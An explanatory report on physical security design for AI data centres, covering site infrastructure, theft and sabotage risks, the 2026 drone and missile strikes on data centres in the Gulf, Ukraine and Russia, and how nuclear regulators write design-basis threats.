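# Physical security design for AI data centres

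## What an AI data centre contains and what its security must prevent

An AI data centre is a facility used mainly to train or run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. Its potential attackers range from vandals to states. Physical security design includes fences, walls, sensors and guards, but also choices that seem like ordinary engineering, such as where the cooling plant stands, how many substations feed the halls, and who needs to enter them.

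To counter these threats, a designer can either specify a particular attack and build the site to defeat it, or change the site itself so that attackers have less to exploit. Most of the hard decisions in the field depend on which approach gives better protection for the money and how each can fail.

### From the fence to the racks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits, treats a group of buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data centre, usually if they lie within 10 km of each other. It ranks sites by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest site in November 2026 at about 1,037 MW and the next two at 946 and 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The largest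 planned site should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. The data centre figures are outside estimates, and Epoch expects roughly one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

The cost of an AI data centre rises with its power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. On this estimate, the computers cost about twice as much as everything that houses, powers and cools them. Others count costs differently. In late 2025 the brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt and the chip maker Nvidia $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

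The equipment that keeps the computers running stands between the fence and the buildings. The substation, an open area of transformers and cables, takes power from the grid. Some sites also burn natural gas in their own turbines. Rows of diesel generators beside the halls start up when the main supply fails. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions plans for one large site that list 238 of them. The generators are meant for short emergencies, partly because running a gigawatt's worth of them would exceed US air-pollution limits within hours. Epoch AI also finds that backup capacity at the largest sites increasingly falls well short of peak load, so the generators may not be able to power a whole campus through a long outage.

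The cooling plant is outdoors because it releases the heat produced in the halls. The basic unit of a hall is the rack, a cabinet a little over 2 metres tall that takes up about half a square metre of floor. A common type holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kW, against about 10 kW for a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, leaves the rack and passes its heat to a loop of water. The water takes the heat outside, where fans or evaporation release it. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), less than half of a site's power reaches the chips, and the other parts of the servers and the cooling take much of the rest. A whole site therefore typically needs 1.2 to 1.4 times the power its IT equipment uses.

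This equipment is so large that Epoch's analysts estimate a site's capacity by counting its fans. A few building designs show little from above, though Epoch expects them to become less workable as power densities rise. Designers therefore mostly cannot protect a big site by keeping its location or rough size secret.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing side of a data centre into four zones: computing, storage, access and management. Very fast links join the chips within a rack, a second high-speed network joins the racks, and some operators run dedicated fibre between sites so that several can train one model. Users and data enter and leave through the access zone. The management zone probably deserves more attention than it gets, because administrators use it to reach a small separate processor on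 each server that can restart the machine, change how it boots and update its firmware, the low-level software beneath the operating system. The draft describes what an intruder could reach but has little on keeping intruders out, since it leaves the perimeter, the building and the power and cooling controls to a companion effort.

Many people also need access to the site. One large site had around 3,000 workers from many firms in July 2025, and Epoch AI acknowledges that vetting them all is hard. Large campuses open in stages, so one hall may be training a model while contractors build the next. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures at this scale as daily, sometimes hourly, which implies that technicians and spare parts regularly pass through rooms that a security designer would rather keep empty.

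### Three kinds of loss

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for sites that must withstand the most capable states. It is meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI developer's critical assets, which means preventing theft, covert tampering and loss of compute.

The main target for a thief is the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. RAND, a US research institute, built its 2024 report on securing AI models around the weights because they embody the developer's investment in data, computing and research, and because a thief could use the model with almost no restraint. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich point out in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that weights run to terabytes, too much to memorise or pass on by speech. A thief has to move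 them out on a device or over a network link, and a defender can monitor both.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes research secrets as techniques and design know-how held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, some of which a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away. A bag search at the exit might find a drive with model weights on it, but it can't stop these leaks. Eavesdroppers can also recover data such as encryption keys from emanations, which are electromagnetic, acoustic or power-line signals. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, but its judgement is informed more by interviews with experts than by measurement, because the designs are proprietary and independent researchers struggle to study them.

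A thief normally wants to leave unnoticed, because guards who learn of the theft while the drive is still inside the fence can recover it. An undetected thief can also come back for the next version of the model.

Covert tampering also depends on secrecy, and for longer, because the attacker wants the owner to keep using the altered hardware or model. IAPS describes attackers who tamper with servers, cables, cooling or power equipment before installation, where the site's guards cannot see them. Malicious firmware is a particular worry because it can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. Tampering is also hard to detect because an operator who finds corrupted results may blame a faulty chip. Guo and Tomlinson explain that some defective chips pass factory tests and then make arithmetic errors without any warning.

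An attacker who only wants to stop the computing has an easier task in at least one respect, because being discovered afterwards matters much less to them. They also may not need to enter the building, since power and cooling equipment stands outside it and losing either can stop the computing. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported that drones hit Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026 and caused temporary outages.

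Because of this difference, a guard force with a given response time could be adequate against theft but nearly useless against an attack on the outdoor plant. Guards who arrive just after a thief has copied the weights may still stop the copy from leaving the site, but guards who arrive just after a saboteur has wrecked a transformer are too late to prevent the loss.

### How AI sites differ from ordinary data centres

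Ordinary data centres also have generators, fences and valuable data, so some of the difference is only one of degree, though a large one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats sites that train leading models as a separate class of infrastructure because so much value is concentrated in one place. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, so each year's largest site has about three times the capacity of the previous year's.

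An ordinary data centre runs many unrelated jobs, so losing one rack mostly affects whoever was using it. A large AI training run instead spreads a single job over many chips that constantly exchange results, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed node can set off a cascade that halts a run lasting several weeks.

However, the loss of a rack should normally erase only the work done since the last checkpoint, a saved snapshot of the model in training from which operators can restart. Some newer methods recompute only the part that was lost. A site may also be running many separate jobs at once, so losing one rack need not stop them all. But if shared power or cooling fails, every rack that depends on them can stop, and restarting has to wait for the repair.

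Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation observes. Keeping several in separate places protects against loss through sabotage, but keeping as few as possible limits the risk of theft. Encryption reduces the risk of theft, but the operator must then protect the keys and still balance availability against confidentiality.

Replacement parts are harder to get than in ordinary computing. Few companies make the key AI hardware, so buyers have little leverage. IAPS adds that AI data centres depend on some components from China, a dependence that an adversary could exploit. Even after an insurance payout, an owner might have to wait for replacement chips.

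Finally, conventional network defences inspect traffic as it enters or leaves the network, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between racks, in volumes that inspection equipment may be unable to handle. An intruder who gets physical access to a hall could therefore also bypass many of the electronic checks.

### Hardening and feature removal

Hardening means adding barriers, sensors, guards or armour so that a given attack fails. A designer cannot choose the thickness of a wall without some idea of what it must withstand, so designers write a design-basis threat (DBT), a description of the attackers and attacks that the site's protection must defeat.

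An enabling feature is a property of the site that a kind of attack requires in order to succeed or be worth attempting. Feature removal means changing the site to eliminate the enabling feature or make it matter less.

Suppose a corner shop is burgled because its owner leaves the day's cash in the till overnight. The owner could fit a steel shutter and an alarm, which is hardening, or remove the enabling feature, the overnight cash, by taking it to the bank every evening and leaving the empty drawer open where passers-by can see it. A burglar with better tools than the owner expected could get through the shutter, but no tool can get cash out of an empty till. However, emptying the till doesn't protect the cigarettes on the shelf, and the owner now walks to the bank each evening with a bag of money. Removing a feature can move the risk somewhere else, and is usually less convenient.

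Building a wall around an AI data centre's only substation is hardening, while building a second substation elsewhere on the site makes the first less critical. The distinction is not always clear, but a rough test is whether the measure would still help if the attacker used a different weapon.

Some security engineers think the field relies too much on hardening. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, contrast an approach that starts from threats and adds controls with one that starts from the losses to prevent and removes whatever the site doesn't need. They expect limited benefit from adding controls to a general-purpose site. Their design has no networking and very few people on site, and it accepts delays and interruptions in service. Many operators would object to these constraints, and the slides report no trial of a finished building.

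### The example campus

Real sites make poor worked examples, since a useful example has to discuss weaknesses. Every calculation from here on uses a fictional campus with these properties:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| IT power | 300 MW, in two equal halls |
| Total power at peak | 360–420 MW |
| Electricity supply | one substation, with diesel generators outdoors |
| Cooling plant | outdoors |
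| Capital cost | about $11.4 billion: $7.8 billion for computing, $3.6 billion for construction |
| Yearly cost | about $2.55 billion, or $7 million a day |
| On-site guards | 240 seconds from any point |
| Police | 720 seconds away |

The capital cost is based on Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, scaled to 300 MW, and the range for total power is based on Epoch's factors of 1.2 to 1.4. The yearly cost comes from a separate Epoch model, which gives $8.5 million per megawatt. That model spreads the price of the hardware and buildings over their working lives and adds energy, labour, maintenance and taxes. Epoch built it for a 1 GW site and says that costs do not scale quite in proportion to size, so $7 million a day is a rough figure for what the owner pays while the halls stand idle. It excludes repairs and the value of delayed research.

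Because each rack draws over 100 kW, the campus has room for somewhat fewer than 3,000. All of them depend on one substation, and on cooling plant and generators that stand in the open. The two response times start when someone raises the alarm. They limit how long an intruder on foot can work undisturbed, but are little help against a drone, which can do its damage well before the guards arrive.

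## Reviewing the attacks on data centres so far

Designers start from past attacks, but there were few on data centres before 2026. Most of the recorded cases come from two wars that year. Iran hit Amazon's cloud sites in the Gulf from March, and Russia and Ukraine hit each other's data centres in the second half of the year. The evidence ranges from operators' damage reports to attackers' unsupported claims.

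| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Iran | Two Amazon sites in the UAE, one in Bahrain | Amazon's own statement |
| About 1 April | Iran | Amazon's cloud operations in Bahrain | Official report of a fire at an unnamed company; an anonymous source named Amazon |
| 18–24 July | Iran | Two sites in Bahrain | Satellite images of damage, extent unknown |
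| July | Russia | A large data centre in Kyiv | Press reports |
| 23 September | Russia | MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv | The company's president |
| September–October | Russia | Several other Ukrainian sites | Mostly Russian defence ministry claims |
| 8, 9 and 11 October | Ukraine | Three Yandex sites in Russia | Yandex's statements |
| October | Ukraine | Sites linked to other large Russian organisations | Press reports |
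| 2 December | Russia | A data centre in Dnipro | Russian defence ministry claim |

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS) at first said only that "objects" had hit data centres in the UAE and caused "sparks and fire". 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 services had failed. Nearly 36 hours after its first notice, AWS confirmed in a statement quoted by The Stack that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a site in Bahrain.

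According to AWS, the strikes damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power, and putting out the fires caused water damage in some cases. The Bahrain site went offline without a direct hit, so preventing direct hits isn't always enough to keep a site running.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* lists the ride-hailing service Careem, two payment apps and several financial firms among those affected.

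The expected recovery time grew quickly. AWS first said recovery would take at least a day because crews had to restore cooling and power, and staff could not go back in before a safety inspection, according to it-daily's *Amazon Web Services under fire*. By 3 March it expected recovery "to be prolonged", Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. On 15 September, nearly 200 days after the first estimate, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one part of its UAE operation. Work on the rest of the UAE operation was still under way, and AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

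Most customers had moved their work elsewhere before AWS declared the data lost, some by using backups. According to Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, AWS has not charged for services in the affected areas since the strikes, so it has been losing revenue there as well as paying for repairs.

It is hard to say how much of the Bahrain loss dates from March, because Iran struck there again. At the start of April, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. The ministry did not name the company, but a source told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Help Net Security reports that Amazon lost a second part of its Bahrain operation that month, which took the whole operation offline.

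In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reports that nobody could verify this at the time. According to Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*, Bloomberg later compared the Guards' photographs with European satellite images and found damage at two sites, one of them a local telecoms company's data centre that houses AWS equipment. The analyst who confirmed the damage could not tell how extensive it was, and Amazon declined to comment. The Clubic article adds that the US government had asked two commercial satellite firms to limit their images of the region. If the Guards' account of the weapon is right, Iran went from attacking Amazon with drones to attacking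 it with cruise missiles in under five months.

Iran's reasons matter to owners assessing whether their own sites could be attacked. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, judges it "highly likely" that Iran meant to hit the UAE sites, because its other strikes had been fairly precise and its drones could easily hit something that large. It suggests that Iran wanted to impose costs on the Gulf states and the United States, to learn what the sites did for enemy forces, and to disrupt daily life. It is less clear whether the March strike in Bahrain was deliberate. An Iranian news agency said it was, but Delo still treated the question as open in November.

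Nobody has established publicly whether the strikes affected US military computing. RUSI thinks Iran very probably didn't know whether the buildings held any military computing. An owner with no military customers therefore can't assume that an attacker will know that it has none, or take it into account.

### Why the spare zones were not enough

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres with their own power and cooling. A region has at least three, far enough apart that a local accident should affect only one. They are also within 100 km of each other, according to Fortune (2026), which makes it practical to keep copies of data synchronised between them.

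According to it-daily, AWS designs a region to survive the loss of one zone. In March, the UAE region lost two of its three. If three equal zones share the work evenly, losing one raises the load on each remaining zone to 1.5 times normal, and losing two raises it to three times normal, even if the last zone still has all the data it needs.

Planning for one loss makes sense when failures are independent, as accidents in different places mostly are. Suppose each of the two halls on the example campus has a 1% chance per year of an outage lasting a month or more. If the causes are independent, the chance that both halls have one in the same year is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. If half of each hall's risk instead comes from an attacker who always hits both halls, each hall is as reliable as before. But the chance of losing both in a year rises to slightly over 0.5%, or about 1 in 200, which is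 about fifty times as high.

The percentages are invented, but the error from assuming independence grows as the halls get more reliable. If each hall has a 0.1% chance of being lost, and the attacker again accounts for half of that, the true risk of losing both is about 500 times the risk calculated by assuming independence. An owner who has worked hard to prevent accidents could therefore badly underestimate the risk from attacks. The example halls also share a substation, so even their accidents would not be fully independent.

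*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure of standard cloud redundancy to physical damage at several sites at once. AWS also said that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. Separating sites by up to 100 km helps protect against a fire or a burst pipe, but long-range drones can easily cover that distance, and an attacker can send them to several sites on the same night.

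Shared infrastructure may have been another weakness. The third UAE zone was not one of the two that went offline in March, yet in September AWS was still working on it and on infrastructure shared by the whole region. Help Net Security gives no reason. The zone's dependence on the shared equipment would explain the work, but so might damage that AWS has not described.

Availability zones are a form of feature removal because they end a customer's dependence on a single building. In the Gulf, customers who used them still depended on a single region, and Iran could attack the whole region.

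### Ukraine and Russia

In July a Russian strike damaged a major data centre in Kyiv, and several local internet providers suspended all or part of their service, according to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026). The account doesn't cover how long the repairs took or which equipment the strike damaged.

The destruction of MiroHost's Kyiv data centre on 23 September is more instructive because the Ukrainian web-hosting company had in effect prepared to lose the building. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the loss affected only about one customer in twenty. MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, which Russia was not bombing, to cover for its Ukrainian sites. Staff were sheltering elsewhere when the strike came.

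Most of the other Ukrainian cases rest on Russian claims. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists strikes on data centres and telecoms sites in September and early October, and another in Dnipro on 2 December. Russia's defence ministry says the data centres it hit processed data or provided communications for Ukrainian forces or security services. CNews offers no independent evidence of this, and the extent of the damage in Dnipro was unknown when it published. It does report problems at several internet and hosting providers after the late September strikes.

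Ukraine's attacks on Yandex, the Russian search and cloud company, are better documented. The first, on 8 October, started a fire at a site in Sasovo and completely halted the site's operations, but injured no one, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). In its first notices, Yandex mentioned only an incident and power problems in one of its availability zones. About 40 minutes after the disruption began, the zone was still unstable and Yandex was advising customers to move some services elsewhere, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

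The next day drones hit a site in Kaluga that Yandex had called its most powerful in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days, damaging major facility* (2026). Yandex said the strike had completely disabled several modules and that it could not yet say when equipment would be working again, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out by* (2026). On 11 October a third strike shut down a site in Vladimir. Yandex then said its cloud was running in emergency mode and told customers to use any other recovery plans they had, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026).

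The failures spread to companies that had nothing to do with the fighting. *드론 한대에 도시 멈췄다…전쟁 표적 된 데이터센터* (윤, 2026) lists online services of the Russian state railway, a digital bank and a mobile operator, as well as taxi and food orders in Kazakhstan.

An industry source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive (The Insider, *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones could take*, 2026). On the example campus, six months of idle halls at $7 million a day would cost about $1.3 billion, not counting repairs. This figure is based on one anonymous estimate for a different kind of site, so it gives only a sense of scale.

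Data was restored faster than equipment. Yandex eventually recovered 97.16% of the affected customer data and lost the rest, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Customers who had already turned on Yandex's backup tools reported no losses. Yandex has since made backup the default for new virtual machines and opened another availability zone at a separate location. It has not disclosed how many customers lost data.

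A backup copy still needs spare data centre capacity to run on. Nearly 90% of Russia's cloud capacity was already in use, and Moscow reportedly had only about 50 MW of data centre capacity to spare, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*. The example campus would need six times as much spare capacity.

It is unclear whether Ukraine chose these sites because of AI. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers, and KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* presents the October attacks as apparently aimed at Russian AI. But it also says that Yandex has five large data centres. Three picked at random would have a 30% chance of including both supercomputer sites, so the choice of sites is weak evidence that AI was the target. The Sasovo site also shares its grounds with a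 machine-tool plant that supplies the defence industry, and the Kyiv Independent could not tell at first which of the two Ukraine had aimed at.

After the Sasovo strike, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres and that Ukraine was responding in kind. This makes it likely that the data centres were the targets, but Ukraine could have retaliated this way without any interest in AI. It is also unclear what happened to the supercomputers. Stokel-Walker writes of damage to AI infrastructure, while Cybernews says nobody knows whether the strike damaged the two at Sasovo.

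Strikes in October also hit sites linked to the internet company VK, the bank Sberbank and Russia's tax service. The number of data centres hit is uncertain, as TechRadar reports about five in one article and six affected regions in another.

### Attacks and plots outside war

On 25 December 2020 a man blew up a motorhome full of explosives beside an AT&T building in Nashville, Tennessee, killing himself and injuring several people. The building was a telephone and internet hub rather than a modern data centre, but data centres can lose power in the same way. Mains power failed, fire and water damage kept the backup generators from taking over, and service failed some hours later when the batteries ran out. Emergency call lines went down in parts of several states, and AT&T needed a few days to restore most services. The FBI concluded that the man had meant to end his own life and found no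 sign of a grievance against anyone in the area, so a security design that considered only people with a reason to attack the company would not have accounted for him.

The clearest plot against a data centre in peacetime came a few months later. In April 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who wanted to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia and hoped to knock out a large part of the internet. Someone had reported his posts on a militia forum, and the supposed explosives supplier he met was an undercover FBI employee whose devices were fake. He pleaded guilty and received a ten-year sentence. The case is evidence that such people exist and that tip-offs can stop them, but he never reached the site, so the plot didn't test its barriers. His hope of crippling the internet was far-fetched, but an attacker who misunderstands the target can still hurt the people inside.

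The US cases in 2026 consisted of threats, vandalism and arrests. They are worth counting as signs of hostility, but an engineer can seldom learn from them which barriers an intruder got through or how long a repair took. The number of arrests also depends on how hard the police are looking.

### How far the record can guide a design

Most of the 2026 cases come from two wars and three attacking states, which often hit the same operators or cities again, so counting every strike as separate evidence would exaggerate how much designers know. The cases show that a state at war may attack several data centres in quick succession, and that repairs can take months longer than first estimated. They are much weaker evidence of how often attacks will happen elsewhere.

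Antoniuk reports that Russia had 181 data centres as of February. If Ukraine hit about five of them in October, the average risk that month was nearly 3% per site. The risk to large, well-known sites was presumably higher, since Ukraine chose its targets. This rate is hard to apply to the example campus because it would be far too high in a country at peace and possibly too low within range of a hostile army.

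Most of the damaged buildings were also general cloud sites, where the main losses were customers' data and services. MiroHost could move its customers because hosting websites takes little computing compared with training a large model. A developer could just as easily keep a checkpoint abroad and still have its model after a strike. Replacing 300 MW of specialised chips would be much harder, so the evidence for keeping distant copies applies well to model weights but poorly to the computers.

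The attacks so far provide little evidence about hardening, because the sites had little protection against attack from the air. Kahn notes that fences, cameras and access controls are mostly meant to stop people on the ground. Russia tightened its protection rules only about six weeks before the first Yandex strike. There is no comparison of armoured and unarmoured sites under similar attack, so nobody can say how much armour would have helped. None of the strikes tested a guard force against an intruder on foot.

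The largest gap in the public record is covert theft. A drone strike produces smoke, failed services and angry customers, so reporters hear of it within hours. A competent thief can copy model weights without disrupting the data centre, so the owner has nothing to announce. A designer would therefore expect to find no such thefts in the public record whether they never happened or happened every year.

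## Writing a design-basis threat

Writing a site's design-basis threat (DBT) takes judgment, because the record of past attacks isn't enough to determine what it should contain. It may have to include attacks that nobody has tried yet. Nuclear regulators have written DBTs since the 1970s. Their procedure is the most developed, and critics have had decades to look for its faults.

### From intelligence to a list of attackers

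The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy, publishes non-binding security guidance that most of its member states use. Its *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* describes a five-step procedure. The government first assigns responsibilities to its agencies, which then assess the threat, turn the assessment into a DBT, use it to regulate operators, and keep it up to date.

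For the assessment, the agencies collect reports from intelligence services, police, customs, operators and the press, and judge how credible each one is. They also look at attacks on other kinds of infrastructure, which matters when a type of site has little history of attacks. The IAEA warns that a system designed only for known threats may fail against later ones, so the agencies should include capabilities that attackers could plausibly have, even if none has shown them.

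A design-basis threat describes attackers rather than attacks. The IAEA lists twenty attributes to consider for each attacker, including motive, intent, willingness to die, numbers, weapons, explosives, tools, vehicles, planning skill, computer skill, money, knowledge of the site and inside help. It distinguishes passive insiders, who only pass on information, from active insiders, who open doors or disable alarms and may or may not be violent. The IAEA also wants agencies to consider attacks from a distance, with drones, missiles or directed-energy weapons.

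To turn this material into a DBT, the agencies first drop attackers who lack the ability or the motive to cause serious harm. They should not drop an attacker because the site's existing defences would stop him. If they left car bombs out of the DBT because the example campus already had a barrier that stops cars, the owner could later remove the barrier to widen the road and still comply. The IAEA also advises caution about dropping a highly capable attacker merely because he seems to have no motive, reasoning that would have ruled out the Nashville bomber.

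The agencies then group the remaining attackers into types. Each type should combine attributes that could really occur together, not the worst attributes of every attacker on file. For example, a disgruntled technician would not normally have a commando unit's weapons.

The agencies then adjust the assumed capabilities for policy reasons. They may raise them to allow for poor data or for attackers who improve over time, or lower them because the burden of protection on society would outweigh its benefit. They also adapt the result to the site's location and layout, and take comments from the operators and other agencies. One authority decides the final wording and is responsible for it. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after an event that changes the threat.

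An operator must first turn the list of attributes into scenarios, each with a route, the time an attacker needs to get through each barrier, and the chance that a sensor or guard notices him. It then designs the site to defeat those scenarios and, where the rules require it, submits the plan to the regulator.

Some regulators don't use a design-basis threat (DBT) for less dangerous sites. They keep the threat information to themselves and give operators a list of measures, such as a type of lock or fence. This approach is cheaper and needs less expertise, but it can't take account of an unusual site. Even where the possible harm is lower, the IAEA recommends considering a full DBT if a highly capable attacker's intentions are unknown or the data are too poor to support a confident assessment. Both conditions seem to hold for AI data centres.

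The Interagency Security Committee, which sets standards for US federal civilian buildings, covers far more sites than a nuclear regulator and organises its DBT differently. Its DBT lists unwanted events, such as a vehicle bomb or a break-in, with a baseline scenario for each. An agency rates its building on a five-level scale, according to factors such as the number of occupants, the building's symbolic value and the importance of the work done there. The rating determines the starting level of protection. If the agency decides against a measure, it must record that it accepts the risk. The record of accepted risks is probably the most useful part for an AI data centre to borrow, because it makes a named person responsible for each gap.

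### What US reactors must defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, has had a design-basis threat (DBT) in federal regulations since 1979, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The current text is in *Purpose and scope*, section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires a plant to withstand well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, and who know which equipment to target. They may attack in one or more groups, through one or more entrances, and may have automatic weapons, explosives, and active or passive help from an insider. The DBT also covers an internal threat, a cyber attack, and vehicle bombs on land and water, which may accompany an assault.

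The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of their bomb, which the NRC sends to operators in confidence. The NRC has two DBTs, one for sabotage and one for the theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon, and the public text describes the attackers in almost the same words for both. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, NRC officials explained why the unpublished requirements for weapons material are stricter. Stolen material could do much more harm, and a thief must get past the defences twice, while a saboteur who is ready to die only has to get in. An AI data centre also faces both sabotage and theft, so one set of attackers is unlikely to suit both.

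As of July 2026, the NRC's rule covers land and water vehicles but not aircraft. In 2003 the NRC took the position that a private guard force could not reasonably defend against an attack from the air, and that this was mainly the federal government's job. Operators therefore don't have to stop an aircraft, but GAO reports that they must still take readily available measures to limit the consequences of an attack.

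Under an older Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (section 50.13 of the same title), a reactor's owner need not design against attacks "by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from 1967, before the first DBT. NRC officials told GAO that it was meant to address a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The same exclusion appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts*, part of a new reactor licensing route that, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*, the NRC affirmed on 25 March 2026.

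Such a rule makes sense because a utility cannot run an air force and the law restricts what private guards may do. For the same reason, the commissioners said in 2003 that plants need not "defeat" an attack, only keep the attackers from destroying vital equipment. But the words "or other person" leave it unclear how far the exclusion extends. The NRC did not use it to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda. The industry, however, argued that certain weapons would mark an attacker as an enemy of the United States, and one commissioner agreed about two of them. The commissioners asked their lawyers which features of an attack would bring it under the exclusion. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but the commissioners never voted on a definition.

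The IAEA recommends dividing responsibility between the state and the operator according to the attacker's capability. The state sets a level of capability above which it takes the main responsibility, though the operator may still help to limit the damage. Capability is easier to apply as a test than identity, because guards can see what an attacker has brought but often can't tell who sent him.

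### How the regulator moved the line after 2001

The NRC issued a new DBT in April 2003, after its threat staff studied how terrorists operated around the world. The staff set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells, and decided against a higher number partly because a bigger group would be easier to detect before it struck. Several cells had acted together in September 2001, but the staff concluded that such cells would not necessarily all attack one plant. Intelligence officials had no information that contradicted this, but they told GAO that the size of a future attack was uncertain and that there was little intelligence on threats to nuclear plants.

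In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to the industry, other agencies and state governments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the violent insider. It argued that a bomb that large was improbable, that the authorities would probably detect it, and that some plants lacked the land to keep vehicles far enough away. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost $1–7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. For the violent insider, it estimated $2–8 million in equipment and $5 million a year in extra staff.

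The staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed some of the weapons. They kept the violent insider and one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The commissioners then removed that weapon and one other, and lowered the weight of equipment each attacker could carry. They also allowed plants that ran background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations to treat an active insider as less likely. One commissioner wanted the larger bomb, with exemptions for plants short of land.

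NRC officials told GAO that the staff had made their changes after further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because the industry had complained, and GAO could not show otherwise. But the people assessing the threat had been collecting the industry's objections at the same time, and they made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. The Department of Energy, which used similar intelligence for comparable sites, kept weapons in its DBT that the NRC left out. GAO concluded that the process created the appearance of industry influence and raised the possibility of actual influence. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, given for the campaign group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), describes the influence as a fact, which goes further than GAO's evidence.

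GAO also criticised the commissioners because they had no agreed criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably stop. The NRC replied that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' judgement and that their voting records already explained the decisions. GAO had read those records and found that individual commissioners relied on different considerations, such as cost or practicality, so an operator could hardly have used the records to predict the next decision.

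The NRC changed its procedure. According to a later GAO update, the threat staff now give senior managers an initial assessment before the industry comments, and another branch evaluates those comments first. Congress had meanwhile ordered the NRC to revise the DBT through public rulemaking and to consider 12 factors, including large explosive devices, modern weapons and attackers with expert knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The NRC published the final rule in March 2007.

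### Why intelligence cannot draw the line

GAO objected to mixing cost and feasibility into the threat assessment, where nobody could see what had been given up. It did not object to the commissioners weighing those factors. Intelligence can indicate what attackers are able to do, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable or who should pay to reduce it.

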